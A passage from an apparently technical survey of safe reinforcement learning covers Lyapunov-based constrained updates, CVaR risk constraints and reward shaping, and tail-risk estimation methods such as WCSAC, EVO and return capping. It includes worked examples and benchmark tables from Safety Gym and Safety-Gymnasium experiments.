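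If the critic's estimate understates the added cost by 0.02 at each step, the total can reach 5.6 because the errors add up over an episode.

The action layer's straight-line approximation can underestimate added cost. Suppose increasing the speed by x adds 0.4x + 0.8x² to expected cost, and the allowance is 0.1. The action layer uses only the first term, so it permits an increase of 0.25. The true added cost is then 0.15, which is 50% more than the allowance.

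Parameter projection and CPO both average the constraint over states sampled from the old policy. An update that adds 0.5 in one fifth of the sampled states and nothing elsewhere adds 0.1 on average, so it passes. But if the new policy spends two fifths of its time in those states, its total cost is 2 + 30 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 8. This weakness is one reason to keep each update small.

Chow and colleagues propose two safeguards. After a policy goes over budget, the algorithm makes an update that only reduces cost. It can also aim for a lower budget, such as 4 instead of 5, to leave room for errors, but this helps only if the margin is larger than the combined errors.

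In their 2019 preprint, Chow and colleagues describe agents that interact with the environment "only through safe policies". In the conference version, they write "near-safe" instead and state that their model-free algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee". The later description is more accurate, and it applies equally to CPO as people run it in practice. Kushwaha and Biron still list whether Lyapunov conditions hold under learned approximations as an open problem for this class of methods.

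### A barrier before the budget runs out

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, keep the same condition but discourage the policy from approaching its limit. Their method, LBPO, adds a penalty to the policy's training objective:

$$-\beta \log\big(\varepsilon - \Delta C\big)$$

ΔC is again the added expected cost of the new action, and β sets the degree of caution. The penalty grows to infinity as ΔC approaches ε.

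In practice, LBPO uses only the slope of this penalty at the current policy, where ΔC is zero. That slope is β/ε times the slope of expected cost, so within one update the barrier acts like an ordinary penalty with weight β/ε. With β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 and a budget of 25, the weight is 0.025 when expected cost is 5, 0.5 when it is 24 and 5 when it is 24.9. This weight rises before cost reaches the budget, whereas a plain Lagrangian weight keeps falling until cost exceeds it. But a large enough step could still cross the limit, because the update does not use the barrier's rise to infinity there.

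Sikchi and colleagues compared methods on 12 Safety Gym tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and three seeds. They measured the share of policies during training whose mean cost exceeded the budget. They also built a simple rule called Backtrack to test how much the constrained updates in earlier methods contribute. Backtrack maximises reward while the policy is within budget and minimises cost while it is not. The table gives the share of unsafe policies for five of the tasks, with final return in brackets as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's. SDDPG is their re-implementation of Chow and colleagues' action projection, because the original code was not available.

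| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SDDPG | Backtrack | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 48% (0.83) | 79% (0.45) | 78% (0.45) | 85% (0.67) | 4% (0.48) |
| PointGoal2 | 60% (0.20) | 75% (0.00) | 98% (0.00) | 94% (0.05) | 34% (0.03) |
| PointPush1 | 51% (0.66) | 14% (0.38) | 12% (0.59) | 19% (0.53) | 0% (0.68) |
| CarGoal1 | 56% (0.45) | 89% (0.08) | 54% (0.10) | 79% (0.50) | 3% (0.38) |
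| CarGoal2 | 61% (0.07) | 57% (0.17) | 68% (0.22) | 84% (0.16) | 0% (0.21) |

LBPO had the fewest violations in all five, and often earned at least as much reward as CPO. Its violations were near zero except on PointGoal2, where even training on cost alone did not produce a safe policy. On the four tasks with a four-legged robot, CPO, SDDPG and LBPO had no violations, but they hardly learned the tasks and earned at most 1.4% of PPO's return.

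Sikchi and colleagues conclude that the recovery rule explains most of how CPO and SDDPG satisfy constraints, since Backtrack uses only that rule and performs comparably. The full results support a weaker claim. On average across the eight tasks with the two simpler robots, 68% of Backtrack's policies were unsafe, compared with 55% for CPO and 49% for SDDPG. The constrained updates apparently prevented some violations, but far fewer than the theory would suggest.

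The measure also favours methods that leave a margin below the limit. CPO may use the whole budget, so if its estimates are noisy, around half of its policies could end up slightly over the limit. The measure ignores the size of these violations. LBPO also started from a policy trained on cost alone, and training that policy requires additional experience.

In a small follow-up experiment, Sikchi and colleagues directly tested the effect of errors in the critic. A point moves away from the origin for ten steps, and its distance from the origin counts as both reward and cost. As they reduced the number of samples for estimating cost, violations rose quickly for CPO and SDDPG but much less for LBPO. In other tests, raising β made the agent more cautious.

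### Adding caution to the choice of action

Lyapunov constraints can also limit the probability of ever entering a dangerous area. Chow and colleagues show that this fits the same framework if the state records whether the agent has already entered the area, so that only the first entry incurs a cost. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) uses such a limit to guide exploration. The agent treats every unvisited state as probably dangerous and keeps a set of states from which it can stay within the limit. It explores with the boldest policy that stays safe inside this set. If it repeatedly visits a new state and returns unharmed, it adds that state to the set.

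Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, address the problem of starting without a safe policy. They combine SDQN with a transformer, a type of network that can draw on the agent's earlier observations. A group of further networks predicts the probability that each action will lead to a violation, and disagreement within the group indicates uncertainty. The agent picks the action with the lowest value of

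$$w_1 \times \text{mean predicted probability} + w_2 \times \text{standard deviation of the predictions}$$

Suppose both weights are 1. An action with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1% scores 6, while one with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 6% scores 10. The agent takes the first, although the second looks slightly safer on average.

Jeddi and colleagues repeated the grid-world test with fixed obstacles and budgets of 1 and 5. Plain SDQN reached a safe policy only at the end of training, while their method met the constraint from the first episodes and reached high reward sooner. SDQN's late success is compatible with the 2018 result, since a method that preserves safety may still take a long time to reach it.

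The early success of the new method is harder to explain, because its violation predictor starts untrained and must learn from examples of collisions. An agent in this grid may also stand still, which carries no penalty away from an obstacle and could help at first. The comparison changes the memory, the predictor and the choice of action together, so it does not show which of them reduced the violations. Jeddi and colleagues also give w₂ as −2,000. The agent minimises the score, so a negative weight favours uncertain actions. Unless the sign is a misprint, that part of the rule encourages exploration instead of caution.

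## How is conditional value-at-risk turned into a reward?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) can be turned into a reward by fixing a threshold. That leaves only the average amount by which outcomes go past the threshold to estimate, and ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise an average. For whole episodes, the agent also has to keep track of its running total. The main practical difficulty is that the agent must still learn from outcomes that are rare by definition.

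### Averaging the worst outcomes

In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that gives both CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and value-at-risk (VaR), the cost that only this fraction exceeds:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t\left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - t)\big]\right\}$$

Here C is the cost of an episode and t is the threshold. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and lowers the second by P(C > t)/α times as much. The sum therefore falls as t rises while more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than t, and it reaches its minimum at the VaR.

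The delivery robot's short route costs 20 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. With α = 0.2, the expression is t + 0.1(20 − t)/0.2, or 10 + 0.5t, for t between 0 and 20. It is lowest at t = 0, where it equals 10. This is also the average cost of the worst 20 deliveries in 100, since ten of them cost 20 and ten cost nothing. The short route therefore has a CVaR of 10, although its mean cost is only 2. The long route always costs 1, so its mean cost and CVaR are both 1.

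A budget on CVaR is therefore much stricter than the same budget on the mean. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction p of its deliveries, its CVaR is 1 + 9.5p for any p up to about 0.89. With a budget of 1.5, it can take the short route about 5% of the time, compared with 50% under the same budget on the mean. A policy that keeps CVaR within the budget also keeps the mean within it, and its cost exceeds the budget in at most a fraction α of episodes.

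### Three different uses of CVaR

Some methods, such as *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025), maximise the CVaR of the return, meaning the average return of the worst episodes. This objective has no separate cost or budget, so a designer has to express any harm as lost reward.

Other methods maximise the average return and use CVaR as a constraint on whole episodes. WCSAC applies it to total cost. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the return, requiring the average return in the worst episodes to meet a minimum. Its algorithm, CPPO, adjusts that minimum during training according to recent returns, so it is not a fixed safety budget.

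CVaR can also apply to a quantity measured at every step. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) limit a robot's average speed over its fastest steps.

Limiting the CVaR of each step's cost can give very different results from limiting the CVaR of each episode's total cost. Suppose one robot is unsafe for 10 steps of every 100-step episode, while another is safe in nine episodes out of ten and unsafe throughout the tenth. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1. With α = 0.1, the CVaR of a single step's cost is 1 for both robots, because both are unsafe on a tenth of all steps. The CVaR of an episode's total cost is 10 for the first robot and 100 for the second.

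*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) states its goal in terms of the CVaR of the total violation cost, but its algorithm estimates risk from samples of single-step costs. The reduction in collisions it reports in simulation is therefore weak evidence about the episodes with the highest total violation cost.

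### Why the agent needs a running total

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state when the agent takes the best action. The equation omits the past because, when the agent maximises an average, an earlier cost lowers the value of every option by the same amount.

What happened earlier in the episode does matter for CVaR. Suppose the robot makes several deliveries per episode and the threshold t is 20. The table shows how much the last delivery adds to the expected excess over the threshold.

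| Cost so far | Added by the short route | Added by the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 20 or more | 2 | 1 |

If the robot has accumulated no cost so far, it can choose whichever route earns more. At a cost of 19, the short route is much riskier. Once the cost passes the threshold, only the mean cost matters. The location is the same in all three cases, so a policy that observes only the location cannot choose correctly in all of them.

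The remedy is to add the running cost to the state. Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that an optimal policy needs no other information about the past. For a fixed t, the agent then solves an ordinary task with this reward:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at every step before the last}\\[2pt] -\max(0,\, C - t)/\alpha & \text{at the end of the episode}\end{cases}$$

An outer search finds the best t. The reward is sparse, arriving only when the episode ends, so the agent has to learn which of perhaps a thousand actions caused the excess.

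This approach measures static risk, the risk of the whole episode as seen from its start. Under static risk, the agent's preferences can change partway through the episode. Suppose the robot can use a path with zero cost on four days in five. On the fifth day roadworks close it, and the robot must choose between the short route and a long route that now always has a cost of 3. If the robot plans in advance with α = 0.2, the worst fifth of days are the roadworks days. On those days the short route has an average cost of 2 and the long route a cost of 3, so the robot plans to take the short route. But if it recalculates CVaR once it meets the roadworks, the short route scores 10 and the long route 3, so it switches to the long route.

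A nested risk measure avoids the reversal by applying CVaR again at each stage. It has a step-by-step equation and needs no running total, but is harder to interpret. In the roadworks example, it gives the short route a score of 10 from the outset because it takes the worst fifth of outcomes within the worst fifth of days. With ten such stages, it could focus on about one outcome in ten million. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that nested measures often make agents overly conservative. They also cite Lim and Malik's 2022 result that a common shortcut, in which an agent with a distributional critic picks the action with the best CVaR at each step, produces a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested risk.

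The usual way to prevent the reversal is to keep the threshold chosen at the start. In the example that threshold is 0, so on a roadworks day the robot compares mean costs of 2 and 3 and keeps to its plan. However, that plan still has a 10% chance of a collision on that day. A designer who wants the robot to be safe every day, even when the day starts badly, needs a different risk measure.

Entropic risk, another alternative, is (1/b) log E[exp(bC)], where b > 0 sets the degree of caution. It has no threshold and counts every outcome, with weights that grow exponentially with cost. When costs are undiscounted, it can be computed step by step without a running total, because the exponential of a sum is a product. However, it is sensitive to the scale of costs. With b = 0.1, the short route has an entropic risk of 4.9, and doubling the cost of a collision raises that to 18.5, whereas the route's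 CVaR only doubles.

### From a sparse reward to a dense one

Muni and colleagues spread the final penalty over the episode. They maximise the CVaR of the return G, for which the formula becomes

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_t\left\{\, t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, t - G)\big]\right\}$$

The agent carries a number z, which records how far it is ahead of the threshold (positive) or behind it (negative). It starts at −t and changes to (z + r)/γ after a reward r. Dividing by γ keeps z in the units of the current step, since later rewards count for less. The reward for each step is the resulting reduction in the shortfall:

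$$\tilde r = \max(0,\, -z) - \max\big(0,\, -(z + r)\big)$$

Their worked example has γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.

| Step | Original reward | z before the step | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The agent gets no reward for the first gain because it is not behind, but that gain builds a cushion that absorbs two of the three units lost at step 2. The gain at step 3 counts in full because it reduces a shortfall. The new rewards have a discounted total of −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. This matches the shortfall in the original return, which is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, or 0.25 below the threshold.

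In an episode that ends, this reward equals the sparse reward (without the factor 1/α) plus potential-based shaping, with Φ = −max(0, −z) before the end and Φ = 0 at the end. The 1999 invariance theorem therefore guarantees that both rewards have the same best policy. In an endless task, the sparse penalty is never applied, but the shaping terms supply it. An outstanding shortfall in z grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the last term in the sum of the shaping terms does not vanish.

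The change also fixes a problem with learning. In an endless task, the older Bellman equation contains no reward, so a value of zero everywhere solves it, and Muni and colleagues prove that this is the only bounded solution. An algorithm that starts with all values at zero would therefore never change them. They prove that the new equation has exactly one bounded solution, the correct one, and that each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error at least a hundredfold.

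They also prove that a version of Q-learning converges with probability one, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a standard rate. The algorithm rounds z to a grid with spacing Δ, which can lower the achieved CVaR by up to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

With γ = 0.9, Δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the limit is 1.8. Halving α doubles it, so rarer outcomes require a finer grid.

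A single observed transition can update the estimates for every z on the grid, because the next z can be calculated from the reward. One training run therefore yields policies for all levels of α.

Muni and colleagues tested this on a grid where a robot loses 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 values of z and ten seeds, and ran each policy 10,000 times. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the robot entered fewer craters and shifted to a longer, safer route. At small α, its worst returns were better on average than those of a policy trained on the mean. Q-learning closely matched the solution computed from a known model except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the route changes. The test supports the theory, but it used a small grid and a table of values, and the convergence proof does not cover neural networks.

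### A reward for risky steps

A limit on a per-step quantity gives a simpler reward because it needs no running total. Lee and colleagues derive this reward for optimised certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and whose members all involve a search over a threshold. Let v be the robot's speed and v_lim its limit. The constraint is CVaR(v) ≤ v_lim, with the CVaR taken over all steps of the robot's runs and later steps discounted. The derivation takes three steps.

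1. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the constraint holds if some threshold t satisfies t + E[max(0, v − t)]/α ≤ v_lim. The algorithm can therefore search for t and the policy together.
2. The Lagrangian adds λ times the unused allowance to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\Big(v_{\text{lim}} - t - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, v - t)\big]\Big)$$

3. Both expectations are averages over the same steps, so each step can carry its own share:

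$$r + \lambda\Big(v_{\text{lim}} - t - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\, v - t)\Big)$$

Lee and colleagues write t with the opposite sign. With a limit of 2, t = 1.8, α = 0.3 and λ = 1, a step at speed 1.7 earns a bonus of 0.2. A step at speed 2.1 incurs a net penalty of 0.8, because its excess of 0.3 over t is divided by α, and the resulting penalty of 1 is only partly offset by the 0.2 bonus.

PPO trains the policy on this reward with t and λ fixed, and both are then updated using a new batch of runs. The threshold t rises when more than a fraction α of steps are faster than t and falls when fewer are, so it comes to estimate the VaR of speed. The penalty weight λ, which sets the trade-off between reward and the constraint, follows the usual Lagrangian update with the estimated CVaR in place of mean cost. In tests on four simulated walking and swimming robots, with α = 0.3 and random noise in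 every action, t settled near the speed that the trained robot exceeded on 30% of steps.

The robot can meet this constraint and still break the speed limit on 15% of its steps. This happens if half of the fastest 30% of steps are at 2.2 and half are at 1.8, because their average is exactly 2. An episode of 1,000 steps would then have 150 violations, six times the usual budget of 25.

In the navigation tasks, v is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 0. With t = 0, the formula reduces to r − λv/α, an ordinary cost penalty. Lee and colleagues report zero costs for the trained agents in these tasks, which is evidence for a Lagrangian method with a budget of zero but little evidence for CVaR.

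The Lagrangian solution matches the constrained one only if, for every threshold near the best one, a policy exists that satisfies the constraint with some margin. The convergence proof guarantees only an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best solution. Training is also slow, taking 5 to 18 million steps, because each update of t and λ assumes the policy is already nearly optimal for their current values.

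### Penalties for episodes over budget

A designer can also fix the threshold at the budget d instead of searching for it. Jiang and colleagues penalise only the episodes that go over budget, and they show that the form of the penalty determines which constraint it represents. The table shows three forms of the penalty applied to the short route with a budget of 1.5.

| Penalty for an episode over budget | Average penalty on the short route | Quantity it controls |
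|---|---|---|
| λ times its whole cost | 2λ | Expected cost |
| λ times its excess over d | 1.85λ | Expected excess |
| λ, whatever the cost | 0.1λ | Share of episodes over budget |

The first form is the one whose large enough weights keep mean cost within the budget. For the second, Jiang and colleagues prove that for every λ > 0, the best policy also solves a constrained task: it earns the most reward among policies whose expected excess is at most some level. That level is no higher than

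$$\frac{\text{best reward without a constraint} - \text{best reward if no episode may exceed } d}{\lambda}$$

and so shrinks to zero as λ grows. They also prove that a large enough λ keeps the share of episodes over budget below any chosen level, and that a suitable change of penalty makes the task equivalent to one with a limit on that share. A flat charge per episode is the simplest example, since its average is λ times the share.

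Jiang and colleagues call the limit on expected excess a CVaR constraint, but it does not fix the average cost of the worst fraction α. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, if the expected excess is at most 0.05, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is at most d + 0.05/0.2, or 0.25 above the budget d. The designer also sets the level only indirectly, by choosing λ, so reaching a particular level takes trial and error.

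The second form can be applied step by step, penalizing the agent for the excess when it first crosses the budget and for all further cost after that. Without discounting, this is the same construction as Muni and colleagues' dense reward, with the threshold fixed in advance.

### Learning from rare episodes

The standard way to train a neural network on CVaR is a policy gradient that Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published in 2015. It collects N episodes, finds the VaR of their returns, q, and estimates the direction of improvement from the episodes at or below q:

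$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i \le q} (G_i - q)\;\nabla \log P(\text{actions in episode } i)$$

With α = 0.05, the algorithm uses only 20 episodes from a batch of 400 and discards the rest. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this makes learning less efficient by a factor of 1/α, here 20.

They also describe what they call blindness to success. In their Guarded Maze, the short path to the goal crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a random payment, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. Crossing costs 6.4 on average but about 76 in the worst 5% of cases, so an agent optimizing for the worst 5% should take the long path. Early in training, however, the worst 5% of episodes are those where the agent met the guard or never reached the goal. Episodes that reach the goal by the long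 path are among the better ones, so the algorithm discards them.

Learning can also stop entirely. If more than a fraction α of episodes share the same lowest return, then G − q is zero for every episode that counts, and so is the gradient. In the maze, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and had the same return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a share b of episodes is tied in this way, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

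$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}$$

For a tie of 25%, α = 0.05 and batches of 400, that is less than one in ten million over a million updates.

Their remedy, CeSoR, starts training with the ordinary average (α = 1) and lowers α gradually, so successful episodes count at first. A separate sampler learns which conditions are dangerous, such as a guard who is often present, and produces them more often, while corrected weights remove the resulting bias. They prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction would cut the variance of the gradient by at least the factor α and so recover the lost efficiency. CeSoR learned the long path in the maze, where the standard method failed. However, the sampler needs control over the environment, which suits a simulator but on a real machine would mean seeking out the conditions in which accidents happen. Mead and colleagues add that starting from the ordinary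 average can leave the policy stuck on the short path when the two solutions are very different.

Return capping, their own answer, keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that if the cap is the VaR of the best policy, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. This agrees with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, because

$$\min(G, t) = t - \max(0,\, t - G)$$

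so capping at t and penalising the shortfall below t are the same thing. A step earns the increase in the capped running total, which without discounting equals Muni and colleagues' reward. The main difference lies in how the two methods find the threshold. Return capping moves the cap part of the way towards the VaR of the latest batch after each update, and never lets it fall below a set minimum. Any policy's CVaR is a safe choice for that minimum, since it cannot exceed the VaR of the best policy.

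On a harder version of the Guarded Maze, Mead and colleagues ran each method with six seeds. All six runs with return capping learned the long path. A version of PPO that trains only on the worst episodes learned it in two runs, settled on the short path in one and failed to reach the goal in three. No run with the standard CVaR gradient reached the goal. In a driving task, the PPO version did about as well as return capping in six of eight runs. The other two never learned to reach the goal, and Mead and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

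The results depended heavily on the minimum cap. In both mazes, the theoretically ideal value gave the worst results, because with a high cap the agent soon settled on the short path and stopped exploring. A low minimum made path length irrelevant at first, which gave the agent time to find the long path. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a low minimum did not work reliably, so Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a policy trained on the ordinary average. Training that policy took another 400,000 steps.

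## How often do policies trained against tail risk exceed their limits?

Some policies trained against tail risk almost never exceed their limits, while others do so in more than a third of episodes. How often a policy exceeds its limit depends heavily on how the algorithm estimates the cost of the worst episodes. The simplest way is to average the costs of the bad episodes it has sampled. The algorithm can also assume that costs follow a bell curve, or learn the shape of the tail. The estimate becomes less reliable as α, the fraction of episodes that counts as the worst, gets smaller. In the test with the most seeds, one CVaR-constrained method had no safe seeds on one task and 87% on another.

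### Estimates from samples

CPPO, from 2022, samples a batch of episodes and raises a penalty when the average return of the worst ones falls below a minimum. Ying and colleagues designed it to withstand two kinds of disturbance. The agent may observe the wrong state, for example because of a faulty sensor, or the environment may behave differently from the one it trained in. They prove that the damage from either depends on the gap in value between the best and the worst state. If the dynamics change, the loss of return is at most

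$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{largest shift in transition probability})\times(\text{value gap})$$

With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 198, so if the disturbance moves 1% of the probability to different next states, the bound allows a loss of almost twice the gap. The bound is too loose to predict how a robot will perform, but it explains why CPPO aims to narrow the gap by improving the worst returns. CPPO uses CVaR instead of the single worst state because planning for the worst state tends to make an agent too cautious.

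Ying and colleagues report that CPPO earned higher returns than other methods on simulated robots and was more robust to disturbed observations and dynamics. CPPO constrains return instead of a separate cost, so these results don't measure how often the agent exceeds a cost limit.

Lee and colleagues measured cost for their per-step CVaR method and for unconstrained PPO on four navigation tasks, with random noise in every action. The table shows averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

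| Task | PPO cost | Constrained cost | PPO reward | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Avoiding all cost meant giving up almost 90% of the reward on the button task, but on the pushing task the constrained robot earned more reward than PPO. However, ten episodes without cost are too few to verify that a policy meets a zero-cost limit.

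Lee and colleagues also say that their method is the only PPO-based one to reach zero violations. Their table includes no other constrained method, and for this comparison they cite the results that Ji and colleagues published with Safety-Gymnasium. Those methods had a budget of 25, so their training did not require reducing cost to zero. A fair comparison would give them a budget of zero and the same noisy actions.

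### Assuming a bell curve

An algorithm needs fewer samples if it assumes a shape for the distribution of costs. WCSAC, a version of SAC from 2021, has a critic that estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of future cost, and treats the distribution as Gaussian (a bell curve). CVaR then has a closed form:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + k_\alpha\,\sigma, \qquad k_\alpha = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

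where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability α. The multiplier k is 0.80 for α = 0.5, 1.75 for α = 0.1 and 2.42 for α = 0.02. The critic learns from every episode, not only from the worst ones, so the estimate is steadier than an average of a few bad episodes.

The formula can also be badly wrong. The cost of the delivery robot's short route has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6. For α = 0.5, the formula gives a CVaR of 6.8, but the true value is 4. For α = 0.1, it gives 12.5, but the worst tenth of deliveries all cost 20. The formula overestimates the average cost of the worse half of deliveries and underestimates that of the worst few, which matter most to a risk-averse designer. With a budget of 15 and α = 0.05, the estimate would be 14.4, and the short route would pass.

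Tangri and Calliess measured this error for policies they had trained on two tasks. In a walking task with limited battery power, the cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian distribution would put about one episode in a billion beyond that point, but the actual rate was around two million times higher. In a navigation task, the limit was 5.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the actual rate was about 30,000 times the Gaussian one. WCSAC's formula is usually applied much less far into the tail, so these figures exaggerate the error in a typical CVaR estimate.

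In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested WCSAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. WCSAC clearly exceeded the budget on two of them, a half-cheetah with a speed limit and a small car driving in circles. They attribute this to WCSAC's neglect of extreme samples, but the experiment does not isolate that cause because the compared methods also update the policy differently.

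### Learning the shape of the tail

A later version of WCSAC, from 2023, drops the Gaussian assumption. Its critic takes a fraction, such as 0.9, as an extra input and returns the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. Averaging the critic's outputs for fractions between 1 − α and 1 gives an estimate of CVaR for any shape of distribution.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses the same kind of critic but updates the penalty weight λ differently. In WCSAC, λ depends on the critic's estimate of risk, so if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. Safe Langevin SAC instead replaces mean cost in the usual Lagrangian update with the CVaR of recent episode costs.

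Suppose nine of the last ten episodes had a cost of 12 and the tenth had a cost of 92, with a budget of 25. The mean cost is 20, so an ordinary Lagrangian method would lower λ. With α = 0.5, this method instead uses the mean of the worst five episodes, which is 28, and raises λ. Its other main change is to train several reward critics in parallel, with random noise added to their updates to keep them from settling on the same poor estimate.

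Keswani and colleagues trained each method with five seeds on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and ran 30 test episodes. The table shows the number of tasks on which the average cost exceeded 25. TD3 is a successor to DDPG.

| Method | Tasks over budget, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| SAC with the Lagrangian method | 4 |
| SAC with PID control of λ | 3 |
| TD3 with the Lagrangian method | 2 |
| TD3 with PID control of λ | 5 |
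| WCSAC (2023 version) | 1 |
| Safe Langevin SAC | 0 |

Both methods with a CVaR constraint did better than the four that limit mean cost. Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest cost on seven tasks, including a tie with WCSAC at zero on the half-cheetah. WCSAC was safer on the other three, all navigation tasks, though it earned less reward there.

Some seeds exceeded the cost limit of 25 even though the mean was below it. On the hopping robot, Safe Langevin SAC had a mean cost of 12.5 with a spread across seeds of 23.4. Because cost cannot be negative, at least one seed must have exceeded 25 to produce a spread that large. The same is true of the task in which a wheeled robot drives in circles, where the mean was 19.2 and the spread 20.2.

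In a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, the budget was only 0.1 collisions or departures from the road per episode. Every method, including Safe Langevin SAC, settled above it. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictability of the traffic, which no policy can remove. If that is right, the budget may have been impossible to meet, and a better critic would not have helped.

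The setting for α also matters here. Both CVaR methods used α = 0.5, so they limited the average cost of the worse half of episodes, which is hardly a tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that if costs above the median follow an exponential curve, meeting this constraint keeps the share of episodes over budget to at most 0.5/e, or about 18%. A designer who wants fewer than 2% of episodes over budget would need a smaller α, and that makes the critic's job harder. They bound the error in CVaR by

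$$\frac{\text{root-mean-square error of the critic's estimates}}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

If the critic's typical error is 2, its CVaR estimate may be off by up to 2.8 with α = 0.5 and up to 14 with α = 0.02. The bound allows for all the errors being in the tail, where the critic has the least training data.

Gao and colleagues address the shortage of tail samples with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for rare events such as floods. One of its main results is that, above a high enough threshold, the excess over the threshold follows a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the original distribution looks like (under mild conditions). That distribution has only two parameters, so a small number of samples can fix its shape. Their algorithm, EVO, takes the episodes that cost more than average, fits the distribution to the excess, and adds a safety margin:

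$$\text{mean cost} + \frac{\eta}{\xi}\Big[(1-q)^{-\xi} - 1\Big] \le d$$

Here η is the scale of the excess and ξ measures how heavy the tail is. The margin covers a fraction q of the above-average episodes. Suppose the mean cost is 10, η = 5, q = 0.9 and the budget is 25. If ξ is close to zero, the margin is 11.5 and the total of 21.5 is within the budget. If ξ = 0.5, the margin is 21.6 and the total of 31.6 exceeds the budget, so the policy has to become more cautious even though its mean cost is the same.

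On most of the eight tasks, the fitted curve matched the observed costs better than a Gaussian did. With only 20 samples per fit, EVO still kept mean cost within the budget, and fitting took a few seconds in a roughly 12-hour training run. However, the theory requires a high threshold, and the mean is a low one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are not much higher than normal ones.

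To get more samples, EVO reuses episodes from earlier policies and multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the new action probability to the old one. This correction works better for estimating an average than a tail. If an episode that cost 30 is now half as likely, it should still count as a cost of 30, but with half the weight. EVO instead records a cost of 15, which could move the episode out of the tail.

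Gao and colleagues describe EVO as having zero constraint violations. In their charts, this means that once the mean cost over six seeds falls below 25, it stays there. On the navigation tasks, the first policies exceeded the budget. Individual episodes can also exceed 25 while the mean is below it, so the charts do not show that the tail is safe. Their proof likewise covers only expected cost. It holds when the margin is at least as large as the overshoot allowed by CPO's bound, and that overshoot can be more than half of the budget.

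### Why a small α makes the estimate noisy

Tangri and Calliess explain why methods that look at the tail directly struggle when α is small. They compare estimates by their relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true value. For the share p of episodes over the limit, estimated from N episodes, it is

$$\frac{1-p}{pN}$$

If 20% of episodes exceed the limit, a sample of 100 contains about 20 violations, and the estimated violation rate is typically off by 20% of its true value. If only 2% exceed it, the sample contains about two violations, and the typical error rises to 70% of the true value. CVaR estimates have the same problem because only about αN of N episodes fall in the worst fraction α. The gradient used to update the policy is also noisy for this reason, so one lucky or unlucky episode may cause the algorithm to loosen or tighten the policy.

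Batches in these experiments are small. In the battery-limited walking task, each update used 2,000 steps. Even if episodes lasted only 20 steps, a batch would contain 100 of them, and with α = 0.02 only two would be in the tail.

The alternative is to estimate only the mean and the standard deviation, as the first version of WCSAC does, but without assuming a bell curve. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution:

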